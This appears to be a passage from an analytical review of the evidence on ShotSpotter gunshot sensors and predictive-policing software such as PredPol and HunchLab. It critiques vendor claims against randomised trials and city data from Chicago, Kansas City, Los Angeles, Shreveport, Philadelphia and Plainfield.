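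More evidence did not lead to more solved cases. The researchers compared shootings in covered areas with similar shootings elsewhere, again using weights, to see whether police were more likely to clear the case, or mark it as solved. For non-fatal shootings, the odds of clearance were 7 percent higher with sensors in Kansas City (interval: 20 percent lower to 43 percent higher) and 9 percent higher in Chicago (3 percent lower to 22 percent higher). For fatal shootings, the odds were 48 percent higher in Kansas City, but that estimate is based on only about 110 covered cases and its interval includes zero effect. In Chicago, with more than 1,000 covered cases, the odds were 2 percent lower.

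One reason may be that most of the extra casings in Kansas City probably came from gunfire that hit nobody, since police there were no more likely to collect ballistic evidence at a shooting with a victim if it happened in the covered area. In Chicago, police had 45 percent higher odds of recovering a gun after a fatal shooting if it happened in a covered area, but they did not recover guns more often after non-fatal ones.

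Results elsewhere are similar. *Shootings, seizures, and speed* (Boehme, Olson and colleagues, 2025) examines Columbia, South Carolina, a much smaller city than most in earlier evaluations. Police there seized more guns after the sensors arrived. They also found guns sooner when there was no victim or property damage, but no sooner when someone had been hit. In Detroit, Kinsman and colleagues found no effect on the number of arrests for homicides or non-fatal shootings, according to the Ford School's brief. SoundThinking can fairly tell buyers that its system often helps police collect evidence, but not that the evidence solves more shootings.

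### Did shootings fall?

Kansas City's two areas had almost the same number of shootings, but the intervals in the table are wide. The data fit anything from a fall of a fifth to a rise of a tenth in non-fatal shootings, and a city might care a great deal about either. Effects too small for such studies to detect might still justify the cost. The estimate for gun assaults and robberies looks more precise, but it depends on a match between the two areas that may be poor. The report describes the match as perfect, yet its own check lists 1,091 such crimes in the covered area before installation and 460 in the comparison area. This may be a misprint, since every other row agrees, but if the figures are correct, the result for that category means little.

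The only significant fall was in 911 calls about gunfire, which dropped 22 percent. Residents may have stopped calling because they expected the sensors to alert police, though a seller could present the drop as a reduction in shooting. In Detroit, Kinsman and colleagues estimated that ShotSpotter cut gunshot-related 911 calls by 42.1 percent, but the calls began to rise again over the following year. The Ford School concludes that the drop reflected less reporting rather than less shooting. SoundThinking gives a similar explanation for a 50 percent fall in such calls in Pittsburgh, saying that its alerts are now the only notice police get of half the gunfire that residents used to report. If that is right, residents would have reported some of the shootings that only the sensors now report, and the company can't count those as a gain.

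Chicago's results depend heavily on the method. The city tried the sensors in about three square miles in 2012, then extended them to more than half its area in 2017 and 2018. Piza and colleagues ran a separate street-by-street comparison for each of ten stages. On average, a covered area had 15.6 more fatal shootings, 77.5 more non-fatal shootings and about 114 more gun assaults and robberies than its comparison area. All three differences were statistically significant, meaning larger than chance would easily produce. The sensors are unlikely to have caused the extra shootings. It is more likely that the comparison streets did not reproduce conditions in the covered areas, because Chicago began the expansion with its most violent districts after a surge of shootings in 2016.

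Members of the same team analysed the city again in *Staggered deployment of gunshot detection technology in Chicago, IL* (Connealy, Piza and colleagues, 2024). They studied whole police districts instead of streets and used a method designed for staged rollouts, which compares each newly covered district with districts that do not have sensors yet. This time they found no significant effect on shootings. The estimate was 0.9 more fatal shootings per covered district (interval: 0.7 fewer to 2.5 more) and 2.6 more non-fatal ones (interval: 2.3 fewer to 7.6 more). Gun recoveries were 11 percent higher, though the researchers note that this may reflect a wider police effort to get guns off the street.

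Some of the results for individual stages make little sense as effects of the sensors. In the district that got sensors in April 2017, fatal shootings rose and non-fatal ones fell, both significantly. Two analyses also applied different methods to largely the same Chicago data, and one found a large increase in shootings while the other found no detectable change. No single estimate for Chicago deserves much confidence, but neither analysis gives any sign of an overall reduction.

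Several studies of other cities did find one. The table combines the results above with others summarised by Piza and colleagues, by Connealy and colleagues and in the POP Center's *Studies Exploring Acoustic Gunshot Detection Systems’ Efficacy to Reduce Gun Violence*, a list compiled for police.

| City | 911 calls about gunfire or gun crime | Recorded gun violence |
|---|---|---|
| St. Louis | Down about 30% | No significant change |
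| Kansas City | Down 22% | No significant change |
| Denver | No significant change | No significant change |
| Milwaukee | Up | No significant fall |
| Richmond, California | Up | No significant fall in the strictest models, about 30% down in looser ones |
| Chicago, by district | No significant change | No significant change |
| Cincinnati | Down 45% | Gun assaults down 46% |
| Winston-Salem | Not given | Violent gun crime down about 24% |
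| Columbia | Not given | Non-fatal shootings down, fatal ones unchanged |

The Cincinnati figure comes from Mares, who also wrote the police guide to these systems and co-wrote the Winston-Salem study. His Cincinnati study used matched areas without sensors for comparison and counted gun assaults as well as calls, so a drop in reporting by residents cannot easily explain the whole result. But if the system could generally cut gun violence by almost half, shootings in Kansas City should have fallen by a similar amount, and the intervals there rule out falls of more than about 25 percent. Either the sensors worked far better in Cincinnati because of something particular to that city, or other changes in the covered neighbourhoods account for much of the drop.

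Connealy and colleagues suggest that sensors may work better in small, violent areas than across most of a city. That fits Cincinnati and Winston-Salem, but Kansas City's system covered only about 3.5 square miles and the original one in St. Louis about one, so size alone can't explain the results. The police response to alerts may matter more, because people who can't see the sensors will be deterred only if officers regularly turn up and make arrests.

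A study of 68 large counties between 1999 and 2016 also found no significant change in gun homicides. This is poor evidence either way because sensors usually cover a small part of a county, so even a large local effect could be too diluted to detect in the county's total.

### Do faster responses save lives?

Gunshot sensors could save lives without preventing shootings if victims get help sooner. The University of Chicago Crime Lab, a research centre on urban violence, estimated this effect by comparing shootings on either side of the borders between police districts with and without sensors. People shot a few streets apart should otherwise have had similar chances of survival. The researchers published the result in a newspaper opinion article in September 2024, which SoundThinking summarises. Once the sensors were on, the share of victims who died was about 4 percentage points lower on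 the covered side, compared with an overall death rate of 17 percent. That difference would amount to about 85 lives a year, based on the 2,124 shootings in covered areas in 2023.

The researchers put the probability of that benefit at roughly three in four. SoundThinking mentions this in an appendix but leaves it out of the main text, where it gives the figure of 85 lives. It also claims in the appendix that faster response "demonstrably saves lives".

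Districts on either side of a border have different police commanders and working practices as well as different sensor coverage, which could also affect the comparison. Chicago was opening district intelligence centres at about the time it installed the microphones, and those might have improved the response too. The death rate can also fall because police learn of more victims with minor wounds. If 17 of 100 known victims die and sensors lead police to 30 more people with light injuries, the rate drops to 13 percent without anyone being saved. That many additional victims seems unlikely, since hospitals would learn of most people with gunshot wounds anyway, but a smaller number could explain part of the difference.

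If sensors cut a victim's risk of death by about a quarter, fatal shootings should have fallen in covered areas unless more people were shot. Neither Chicago analysis by Piza, Connealy and their colleagues found such a fall. The confidence interval for Kansas City only just includes a reduction of a quarter.

Doctors in Camden, New Jersey, tested the idea more directly with nine years of records from a trauma centre. Police took an average of 3.7 minutes to respond when ShotSpotter was activated and 5.4 minutes when it was not. They drove 36 percent of victims to hospital themselves after an alert, compared with 4 percent after a 911 call. Piza and colleagues report that deaths did not differ significantly. SoundThinking cites the Camden study for its response times but does not mention the finding on deaths. With 627 shootings, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit, so it does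 not refute the Crime Lab's estimate. Nobody has shown that gunshot detection saves lives, though it plausibly could, and that would matter far more than finding extra shell casings.

### Slower responses to other emergencies

Officers searching for shell casings can't answer other calls. In *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, Topper and Ferrazares (2026) measured the effect in Chicago. For 911 calls unrelated to gunfire, police took 22 percent longer to dispatch an officer after ShotSpotter was introduced, and officers reached the scene 13 percent later. The chance that a call ended in an arrest fell by 9 percent.

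Twelve of Chicago's 22 districts received the full system at different times. A fuller draft of the paper, Topper and Ferrazares (2024), uses this staggered rollout to compare the change in each district as it gained sensors with changes in districts that had not. It looks mainly at the most urgent calls, those involving an immediate threat to life, injury or major damage to property. In that draft, dispatch was delayed by about one minute and arrival by about two.

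The proposed cause of the delays is the time officers spent answering alerts. The system doubled the number of gunfire reports that needed an immediate response. Chicago's police answered about 70 alerts a day, each taking three or four officers around 20 minutes on the scene, or about 75 officer-hours a day in total. Consistent with this explanation, the delays were worse on days with fewer officers on duty and at times of day with more alerts. Police also took nearly a minute longer to set out for medical emergencies, where ambulance crews may have to wait for them if the scene is unsafe.

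The arrival figure is less reliable than the dispatch figure because the records include every dispatch time but lack about 45 percent of arrival times. The new intelligence centres, which opened at about the same time, could also have caused the delays. But centres meant to help officers seem unlikely to delay them most on the busiest days, so extra work from alerts is the better explanation.

None of this contradicts the finding that police reach gunfire faster. The Kansas City and Chicago researchers write in Vital City's *Learning about ShotSpotter — and Gun Violence — from Chicago* that Topper and Ferrazares found slower responses to reports of shots fired, but the published result concerns other calls. Alerts have the same priority as the most urgent 911 calls, so when too few officers are available, responding faster to alerts is likely to delay responses to those calls.

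The delays may have come with a benefit. An early version of *The Effect of ShotSpotter Technology on Police Response Times* (Topper and Ferrazares, 2023) reported tentative evidence that gun-related 911 calls ended with an injured victim less often. The 2024 draft found no significant change in the number of gun crime victims citywide, in gun arrests or in the share of gun cases solved.

### After Chicago switched the sensors off

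Chicago ended its contract in September 2024. If alerts had been delaying officers, police should then have reached other emergency calls faster. In May 2026 the University of Chicago Justice Project, a different group from the Crime Lab, published *Chicago After Shotspotter*, a map and short analysis. It reported that, excluding calls about gunshots, police reached the most urgent calls 4.2 minutes sooner in the areas that had lost their sensors.

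The 4.2-minute figure comes from comparing the six months before the shutdown with the six months after. Response times also improved in areas that had never had sensors, so that improvement has to be subtracted from the 4.2 minutes. The group also compared the first nine months of 2024 with the same months of 2025.

| Comparison | Improvement where sensors were removed | Improvement where there were none | Gap |
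|---|---|---|---|
| Six months before and after | 4.2 min | 2.0 min | 2.2 min |
| January to September, 2024 and 2025 | 2.4 min | 1.1 min | 1.3 min |

SoundThinking's most serious objection is that the first comparison sets a mostly summer period against a mostly winter one. To support this, the company published monthly figures from the project's own data. Areas with sensors were up to 1.8 minutes slower than other areas in the spring and early summer of 2024, and more than two minutes faster from December to February. In September, October and November, just after the shutdown, the difference was less than a minute.

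This timing is evidence that the removal wasn't the main cause. Alerts stopped in September, so officers should have had more time at once, not three months later. If crime is lower in winter, as SoundThinking says, ending the alerts should also have freed the least time in the months when the gap was largest. But one year of figures can't prove the company's claim that the pattern is seasonal. That would take figures from the previous winter, when the sensors were still on. The company says that a fair comparison between years would have shown almost no effect, but it hasn't published one. The Justice Project's comparison between years still shows a gap of 1.3 minutes.

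The company also objects that the areas without sensors are poor comparisons because they have much less crime. They do, and subtracting their improvement isolates ShotSpotter's effect only if both kinds of area would otherwise have improved by the same amount. Violent crime was falling in Chicago during this period, which would have freed more police time in the areas that had more of it. That could produce a gap in improvement even without ShotSpotter.

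The complaint about leaving out gunshot calls is less convincing, because other emergencies are the right calls to count when testing whether alerts delayed officers' responses to them. But without gunshot calls, the analysis can't show whether people with gunshot wounds now wait longer, or how many wait when nobody has called for help. Those questions matter at least as much to a city deciding whether to keep the system.

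Robert Vargas, the sociologist who led the work, told city council members that he had not meant to "establish definitive causation", according to Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report* (2026). He said he had looked at a broad range of calls because the company had sold the system to the city as a way to reduce crime. Mayor Brandon Johnson, who had ended the contract, was less careful, and City Journal's *A Weak Justification for Dropping ShotSpotter* (2026) quotes him as saying that "the data proves we're doing what works".

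The data don't prove this, but they fit Topper and Ferrazares's findings. Police responses to other emergency calls slowed by about two minutes when the sensors arrived and sped up by one or two minutes, relative to the rest of the city, after the shutdown. The study of the sensors' arrival is much stronger because it covers twelve districts that gained them at different times. The shutdown happened everywhere at once, so anything else that changed that autumn could explain the faster responses.

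The Justice Project's crime figures have the same weakness. In the areas that lost their sensors, violent crime was 11 percent lower in the first nine months of 2025 than a year earlier, and homicides were 32 percent lower, so the surge in killings that some people had predicted did not happen. But the city was also spending more on violence prevention, and the analysis gives no comparable figures for areas that never had sensors. Homicides might have fallen just as far, or further, if the sensors had stayed on.

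## What did randomised trials of predictive policing find?

Police forces in Los Angeles, Shreveport and Philadelphia took part in randomised trials of software that forecasts where crime will happen. In Los Angeles, and in a related test in the English county of Kent, PredPol's algorithm picked places that later had more crime than those police analysts chose. It is much less clear that patrolling those places reduces crime, because in all three cities the difference in crime between the randomly assigned groups was too small to rule out chance.

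### Atlanta and other early claims

PredPol's first sales evidence was mostly before-and-after comparisons. In a press release, PredPol (2013) announced that street violence had fallen by 6 percent in the parts of North Kent that used the software in a three-month pilot. It also reported a drop in burglary in Alhambra, California.

The claim from Atlanta looked stronger because it included other areas for comparison. The city's police chief and two of PredPol's founders described the pilot in a magazine article, *Atlanta police chief highlights innovative use of PredPol’s predictive policing* (Turner, Brantingham and Mohler, 2014). For 90 days from July 2013, police in two of the city's six zones used the forecasts in their daily planning. Compared with the previous 90 days, crime fell by 8 percent in one of these zones and 9 percent in the other, and rose by 1 to 8 percent in the zones without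 the software. In November the department extended the software to the whole city.

The other zones help to rule out the season as an explanation, since all six had the same summer. But if the department ran the pilot where crime had recently peaked, crime there would probably have fallen anyway. Commanders who know they are running a pilot may also patrol harder. Crime in any zone varies from quarter to quarter, too. There are 15 ways to pick two zones out of six, so even if the software did nothing and the department had chosen the zones at random, the two pilot zones would have had the best results one time in 15.

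PredPol later gave slightly different figures, falls of 7 and 9 percent, in a post republished by Santa Cruz Tech Beat (2014). The post's introduction credited predictive policing with cutting Atlanta's crime rate by 19 percent, more than twice the fall in either pilot zone. By then the whole city was using the software, so no zones were left for comparison. The police said they stopped using it in 2016, in response to MuckRock's public records request *Predictive policing software*.

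### How the aftershock model works

Some property crimes tend to be followed by others nearby, either because the same people return or because the place is an easy target, a speaker explained at a 2024 National Academies workshop (*Place-Based Predictive Policing*, 2025). To use this pattern, PredPol's earthquake-based model divides an area into boxes, gives each a stable background crime rate, and adds a temporary increase after each crime. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) describes the version police used in Los Angeles and Kent. That version used boxes 150 metres on a side, estimated each box's background rate from the past 365 days of crime, and showed officers the 20 boxes with the highest current rates for each shift.

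The formula for the rate is:

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

- λₙ(t) is the expected number of crimes per day in box n at time t.
- μₙ is the background rate of box n.
- tᵢ is the time of an earlier crime in the same box, and Σ means adding up the effects of all such crimes.
- θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime directly sets off.
- ω controls how quickly the extra risk fades, with an average delay of 1/ω days before a follow-on crime.
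- e is a constant, about 2.718.

Suppose a box has a background rate of 0.02 crimes per day, or one every 50 days, and that θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 (all invented numbers). A burglary there immediately adds 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, which doubles the rate to 0.04. The rate falls to about 0.03 after a week and almost to 0.02 after a month.

Nobody can observe which burglaries are aftershocks, so the software estimates that too. It starts with guesses for μ, θ and ω and uses them to calculate the probability that each past crime followed from an earlier one. It then uses those probabilities to improve the values, and repeats the two steps until the values barely change. In the trials, it did this daily at 4 a.m.

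### Three trials with different comparators

A police chief considering buying a forecast needs to know whether it picks better places than the department's existing maps, and whether patrolling those places reduces crime. To test the first, researchers need two groups that patrol in the same way but use different maps, and to test the second they need a group without the targeted patrols.

Mohler and colleagues compared maps in Los Angeles, and RAND did the same in Shreveport. *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) compared three kinds of patrol with ordinary policing. It was separate from the city's trial of gunshot sensors.

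| | Los Angeles | Shreveport | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | PredPol's algorithm | Police department's own model | HunchLab |
| What chance decided | Which map officers got each day | Which three of six districts used forecasts | Which of four approaches each of 20 districts used |
| Comparator | Maps drawn by police analysts | Overtime patrols guided by ordinary crime maps | Ordinary policing without forecasts |
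| Duration | 510 test days in three police divisions, 2011 to 2013 | Seven months in 2012 | Two phases of about three months, 2015 to 2016 |
| Patrol achieved | Nine to ten hours a day in each division's boxes | 5,233 officer-hours, most of them in the first three months | At least half the cars in place for about 3.5 hours of an eight-hour shift |

In the Kent test, researchers scored the algorithm's map and an analyst's map against the same crimes on 58 days. The test involved no randomisation and no patrols, so it can't support PredPol's claim that the software reduced violence in Kent.

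### Did the forecasts beat existing maps?

In Los Angeles, an analyst and the algorithm each marked the same number of boxes on a map, usually 20 per shift. After both maps were ready, a random number determined which one officers would get. Nobody told the officers or their commanders that there were two kinds of map. Because patrols might prevent the crimes a map predicted, the researchers measured accuracy in the Southwest division by scoring each map on the days when officers used the other one.

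The percentages below show recall, here the share of targeted crimes inside the boxes. The intervals are approximate and follow from the counts.

| Area | Algorithm | Analyst | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 60 of 615 (9.8%) | 42 of 615 (6.8%) | 1.4 (1.0 to 2.1) |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 39 of 576 (6.8%) | 23 of 576 (4.0%) | 1.7 (1.0 to 2.8) |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 46 of 986 (4.7%) | 20 of 933 (2.1%) | 2.2 (1.3 to 3.7) |

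The algorithm also predicted about twice as much crime as the analysts in the other two Los Angeles divisions, where the researchers could score the maps only while officers were patrolling the mapped areas. Any one of these results might be partly luck, but the algorithm did better in all five, so its advantage was very probably real.

However, the analysts may have been easy to beat. The analysts in Los Angeles mostly put their boxes on clusters of crimes from the past few days. In Southwest, only 27 percent of an analyst's boxes were still in place the next day, compared with 97 percent of the algorithm's. A month later, 62 percent of the algorithm's boxes were still there. The algorithm's advantage may therefore have come mainly from using a year of crime data, and a simple map of the past year's crime might have done nearly as well.

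The trial did not include such a map. The researchers tested maps of the past three and seven days, and the algorithm outperformed both. In Southwest, the seven-day map predicted 2.9 percent of crimes, slightly more than the analyst did. Mohler and colleagues also cite tests on historical data in which related models outperformed long-term maps. But Jerry Ratcliffe, who led the Philadelphia trial, told the National Academies workshop about a Swedish study in which adding other kinds of data improved forecasts but past crime alone still did "a really good job". No field test has shown that the aftershock part of the model, which distinguishes the product from a pin map, makes much difference.

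The algorithm looks much better when compared with randomly placed boxes, but its advantage varies widely from place to place. In Maidstone, 85 times as much crime fell inside the algorithm's boxes as their share of the land would suggest. In Southwest the figure was 3.5, and a seller could truthfully quote either. The algorithm's recall was only about twice as high in Maidstone, but the district is more than ten times as large, so the same number of boxes covered a far smaller share of it.

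The algorithm also saved analysts time. The Los Angeles analysts spent one and a half to two hours a day on their boxes, and the Kent analyst spent three to four. A department might reasonably pay for that saving even if crime stayed the same.

Crime was about the same whichever map officers had. Foothill had 346 crimes on the 62 days with the algorithm's map and 347 on the 62 days with the analyst's. Southwest had 981 crimes with the algorithm's map and 986 with the analyst's, over 117 days each. North Hollywood had 8.7 crimes a day with the algorithm's map and 8.9 with the analyst's. Across all three areas, crime was about 1 percent lower on the algorithm's days, with a rough interval from 7 percent lower to 5 percent higher.

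This isn't surprising, given how little crime the boxes contained. Without patrols, the algorithm's boxes in Southwest would have contained 4.7 percent of the division's crimes and the analyst's 2.1 percent. Even if officers had prevented every crime in the boxes they patrolled, patrolling the algorithm's boxes would have reduced the division's total by only about 2.5 percentage points more than patrolling the analyst's, unless the patrols also deterred crime outside the boxes.

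### Shreveport's forecasts against ordinary crime maps

The Shreveport police department's model used earlier crimes, disorder calls and other local data to estimate each city block's chance of having at least one property crime in the next month. Officers' maps showed blocks with a chance of 40 to 60 percent in orange and those above 60 percent in red. Three districts sent overtime patrols to the coloured blocks, while three similar districts sent theirs to clusters of recent crime.

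Property crime fell by about 40 offences per district in districts that used forecasts and by 24 in those that did not, compared with the same seven months of 2011. The difference of 16 has a wide 95 percent interval, from roughly 121 fewer crimes per district to 89 more, or from a third fewer to a quarter more. RAND found no statistical evidence that the programme had reduced crime, but the trial could have missed a large benefit.

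The districts also carried out only part of the plan. Commanders were supposed to meet every month to agree what officers would do in the marked blocks, but the meetings never took place. One command, which ran two of the districts, assigned two cars with two officers each and excused those officers from answering calls. The other let its officers answer calls and had them ask residents about drugs. Monthly patrol hours fell from about 1,200 in the first three months to about 400 in the last four. The reasons included illness, more attractive overtime elsewhere and a shortage of air-conditioned cars in summer. The districts without forecasts logged 5,999 hours in all, about 15 percent more than the districts with them.

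Because the two groups patrolled differently, the crime figures are weak evidence about the maps, and officers' comments are more informative. RAND's researchers rode along with some officers and heard them say, when they saw a new map, that they already knew where the hot spots were. The forecasts changed so little that the analysts soon switched from running the model several times a week to once a month. A district commander complained that without a more exact time and place, the programme would just be ordinary hot spot patrol.

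The early results looked much better than the final ones. Over the first four months, each forecast district had about 13 fewer crimes a month than its matched district, relative to the year before, and the difference was statistically significant. In November and December, the forecast districts did worse than their matched districts, by 17 and 20 crimes respectively. If Shreveport had stopped in September, after a pilot only a month longer than Atlanta's, it could have announced a success. RAND warned against relying on the early drop in crime, partly because crime in the two groups of districts had at times diverged just as much before the trial.

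### Where the 7.4 percent reduction came from

Mohler and colleagues reported that patrols using PredPol's algorithm reduced crime by 7.4 percent. To get this figure, they looked at whether a division in Los Angeles had less crime on days when officers spent more time in the boxes marked for patrol. They did not compare algorithm days with analyst days. Every test day had boxes to patrol, so there was no group without targeted patrols.

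On algorithm days, every 1,000 minutes of patrol in the boxes was associated with 0.98 fewer crimes in the division (interval: 0.14 to 1.82 fewer). At average patrol levels, that is 4.3 fewer crimes a week out of about 58, or 7.4 percent, and the interval implies a reduction of about 1 to 14 percent. On analyst days, every 1,000 minutes was associated with 0.47 fewer crimes (interval: 1.47 fewer to 0.54 more).

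The trial randomised which map officers received, but not how long they spent in the boxes. Officers went there when they had time to spare, and they have less of it on days with many burglaries because they have more calls to answer. Days with more patrol would therefore tend to have less crime even if the patrols prevented nothing. The paper infers from the length of officers' stops that new calls determined how much time they had. This problem affects both maps, which may be why more patrol time was associated with less crime whichever map officers used.

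The analysis also does not show that the algorithm's map worked better. Only one of the two slopes is statistically significant, but the difference between them could easily be due to chance, since its interval runs from 1.8 fewer crimes per 1,000 minutes to 0.8 more. The model also estimates that, without any patrols, all three divisions would have had more crime on algorithm days than on analyst days. Because the days were assigned at random, those starting levels should be about equal. The higher starting level on algorithm days offsets most of the steeper decline, which is why the raw totals for the two maps are so close.

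A reduction of 7.4 percent is also hard to reconcile with the crime counts inside the boxes. In Southwest, the algorithm's boxes contained 46 crimes on the days when officers did not have its map and 38 on the days when they did. That is a drop of 8, whereas a drop of 4.3 crimes a week would come to about 70 over the same number of days. Patrols would have to have prevented the other 60 or so elsewhere in the division. Patrols can deter people nearby, as the researchers suggest, but it seems unlikely that so much of the effect fell outside the places officers were patrolling.

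The paper also projects that the algorithm's patrols would save Los Angeles $17.3 million a year compared with no patrols at all. The same calculation gives $8.2 million for the analysts' patrols. For a buyer choosing between the two maps, the relevant figure is the difference of about $9 million, which depends on a gap between the slopes that could be due to chance.

Five of the paper's seven authors had ties to PredPol, two as founders and three as advisory board members. The other two worked for the police forces in the study. The study protected the crime counts from bias by choosing the map at random and not telling officers which kind they were using. These safeguards did not cover the choice of analysis, which mattered a great deal because a simple comparison of the two kinds of day shows almost no difference.

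### Marked cars in Philadelphia

Philadelphia's trial is the only one of the three in which some districts had no targeted patrols. The HunchLab software marked three boxes, each 500 feet on a side, in each participating district for one eight-hour shift a day. In five districts, officers were told about the boxes at roll call. In another five, a marked police car also patrolled the boxes and did little else. Five more used an unmarked car in the same way, and the last five carried on as usual without access to the software. The first phase dealt with property crime. The researchers then reassigned the districts for a second phase on violent crime.

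The boxes proved too small to patrol on their own. Each was little more than a city block, and many streets were one-way, so officers driving through a box had to leave it and circle back. The researchers had planned to count crimes only in the boxes, but after riding with officers they also counted crimes in the ring of similar squares around each one.

In the results below, 1 means no difference from ordinary policing, and the brackets give 95 percent intervals.

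| Patrol response | Number of property crimes, relative to ordinary policing | Odds of any violent crime in a week, relative to ordinary policing |
|---|---|---|
| Roll call only | 1.11 (0.43 to 2.75) | 1.62 (0.52 to 5.48) |
| Marked car | 0.69 (0.27 to 1.78) | 1.40 (0.43 to 4.52) |
| Unmarked car | 1.13 (0.43 to 2.84) | 0.95 (0.28 to 3.12) |

Marked car patrols were associated with 31 percent fewer property crimes, but the confidence interval ran from 73 percent fewer to 78 percent more. In the eight hours after the cars left, the chance of a property crime was about 40 percent lower, but this result was not statistically significant either. The intervals are wide mainly because such small areas have very little crime.

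The marked cars could plausibly have reduced property crime. Offenders can see them, and a review cited by Ratcliffe and colleagues found that 80 percent of police projects focused on crime hot spots reported notable reductions. But the trial tested three kinds of patrol against two kinds of crime, so one encouraging result was likely to appear by chance. The odds of violent crime were 40 percent higher with marked cars, and nobody concludes from this that marked cars cause violence. The fall in property crime deserves some of the same scepticism, though there is more reason to expect marked cars to reduce crime than to increase it.

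Even if the benefit was real, it was small in absolute terms. Ratcliffe told the National Academies workshop that the 31 percent amounted to three crimes over three months in three patrolled boxes. A car on duty for 90 eight-hour shifts works 720 hours, so each crime prevented would have taken 240 hours of patrol, usually by two officers. Some of the benefit may have spread to other streets or later hours, which would mean fewer hours of patrol per crime prevented.

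Mohler and colleagues describe an earlier Philadelphia experiment that used much heavier patrols. Officers on foot covered 60 hot spots for 16 hours a day, five days a week, and crime there was 23 percent lower than in comparable hot spots. The researchers chose the hot spots by ranking places on three years of past crime, without forecasting software. This suggests that the amount of patrol may matter more than how sophisticated the map is.

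The HunchLab trial can't settle that because it had no group of cars patrolling boxes from another map, and a marked car sent to an analyst's boxes might have done just as well. The trial also wasn't a fair test of HunchLab's accuracy, since the researchers required three boxes in every district, including quiet ones. The software also shuffled its selections slightly because officers in another city had found returning to the same place boring. Under those limits, the boxes and the squares around them covered 6.8 percent of the area of the ordinary-policing districts and contained 13.9 percent of their property crimes.

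None of the researchers had a financial interest in HunchLab's makers, although some worked for the Philadelphia police. The researchers called their evidence for the marked cars "modest". *The Effectiveness of Big Data-Driven Predictive Policing* (2024), a later systematic review led by Youngsub Lee of University College London, describes the 31 percent fall as a significant effect, although it was not statistically significant.

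### Systematic reviews and European evaluations

Lee's team found 161 studies of place-based forecasting. Only six took place in the field, and the rest used past data. Of the 134 that tested a new forecasting model on old crime records, 130 reported favourable results. The team suspects that researchers are less likely to publish failures.

Only three of the six field studies tested for displacement, which means checking whether crime had moved elsewhere, and one, on traffic crashes in Nashville, gave no information about a control group. The R Street Institute describes all six as randomised and tested for displacement. The review excluded forecasts based on crime records alone, so it omits the Los Angeles and Kent study, but it includes the studies in Shreveport and Philadelphia. Another of the six tested police patrols in Indianapolis. Violent crime fell significantly in places that ranked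 high for social harm, a measure that includes drug overdoses, but not in places chosen mainly for their violent crime.

R Street's recent overview of predictive policing cites no randomised trial newer than these. Some evaluations elsewhere in Europe have been encouraging but less conclusive. *Crime prediction for more agile policing in cities*, a case study from the United Nations telecommunications agency (ITU), lists an evaluation by Germany's Max Planck Institute that found "moderate effects" in Baden-Württemberg, and a Dutch pilot in which more than 30 percent of thefts occurred in the zones the algorithm had marked. That is several times the share that fell inside PredPol's boxes in Kent, but the Dutch police may just have marked much more of the map.

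## Did the crime predictions come true in everyday use?

Few of the predictions came true. In Plainfield, New Jersey, fewer than one in 200 of PredPol's predictions matched a crime that police later recorded. In Chicago, fewer than one in 100 people on a police list of likely homicide victims died by homicide in the following year. Both figures are low mainly because the events are rare, and the forecasts of robbery, assault and homicide did much better than chance. But police made little use of them, and there is no good evidence that the forecasts prevented any crime in either city.

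### Predictions that nobody followed

A police visit might prevent the predicted crime, so The Markup tested only boxes that officers had not visited. To do this, it needed patrol logs as well as predictions. It asked 38 police departments for logs, and only Plainfield supplied more than a few days' worth.

According to Plainfield's logs, officers were in just 129 of the 23,760 boxes between February 25 and December 18, 2018. The Markup at first assumed the records were incomplete. Police officials then explained that the department had bought the software but rarely, if ever, used it to direct patrols, so the 129 visits were coincidences. "I don't believe we really used it that often, if at all," Captain David Guarino told The Markup. Plainfield was therefore a good place to test the forecasts, because patrols sent in response to them had little chance to prevent the predicted crimes. But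 the test can't show whether following the forecasts would have reduced crime.

Of the remaining 23,631 predictions, fewer than 100 were correct, meaning that police recorded a crime of the predicted type in the box during the shift, which lasted 11 hours and 15 minutes. The Markup was generous about location and drew each box 600 feet wide instead of 500. Two categories made up about two-thirds of the predictions:

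| | Robbery and aggravated assault | Burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 5,722 | 10,141 |
| Crimes reported | 139 | 116 |
| Crimes that matched a prediction (recall) | 20 (14%) | 8 (7%) |
| Predictions that matched a crime (precision) | 32 (0.6%) | 0.1% |
| Estimated precision of randomly chosen boxes | 0.05% | 0.04% |

The result depends heavily on what counts as a match. When The Markup counted a report of any crime as a match, 18 percent of predictions had one. But those reports included ShotSpotter alerts, as well as marijuana possession and drinking in public, which officers often discover themselves.

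Officers visited 81 boxes in these two categories, and none had a matching crime. At the rates in the table, 81 unvisited boxes would have had only about 0.3 matches, so this result is little evidence of deterrence, though a seller could present it that way.

Geolitica, as PredPol was called by 2023, did not respond to the findings. SoundThinking, which had hired Geolitica's engineers, said only that it had not bought the code behind the predictions. Geolitica had earlier told police in Elgin, Illinois, that the software "may not be particularly effective in communities that have little crime", according to a thesis by Elgin's police chief. Plainfield has only about 54,000 residents, so crime there may have been hard to predict, but the company still sold the city a subscription.

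The company's website also carried praise from a Plainfield sergeant, who described a robbery 10 feet from a predicted location and said he trained more than 100 officers to patrol the boxes. Guarino said he was not familiar with the incident. The robbery may well have happened, since the software matched about two robberies or assaults a month, but a single success does not show how many predictions failed.

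### How would randomly chosen boxes have done?

Even perfect forecasts would have had a low hit rate. Police recorded only 336 crimes of the predicted types in the period, so if each had matched one prediction, 1.4 percent of predictions would have been correct. Some crimes could match more than one prediction because shifts and boxes overlapped, but the maximum would still have been 2 or 3 percent. The actual rate of under half a percent is therefore partly a result of drawing 80 boxes a day in a city with about one relevant crime a day.

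The published figures are enough for a rough estimate of what random boxes would have scored. Plainfield covers about six square miles, or roughly 465 boxes of the size The Markup used. The test lasted 297 days, or 7,128 hours. For a box and shift chosen at random, the expected number of robberies and aggravated assaults is:

139 × (1 ÷ 465) × (11.25 ÷ 7,128) = 0.00047, or about 0.05 percent

At that rate, 5,722 random boxes would have produced about three matches. The software produced 32, roughly twelve times as many. Some of that advantage could come from predicting more of these crimes for the busier shifts. But even perfect timing could only about double the number of matches from random boxes, so the software must also have picked better places.

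The software matched eight burglaries, and random boxes would have matched about four. A difference that small could be luck. Victims often can't say when a break-in happened, which makes it harder for any burglary forecast to match the right shift.

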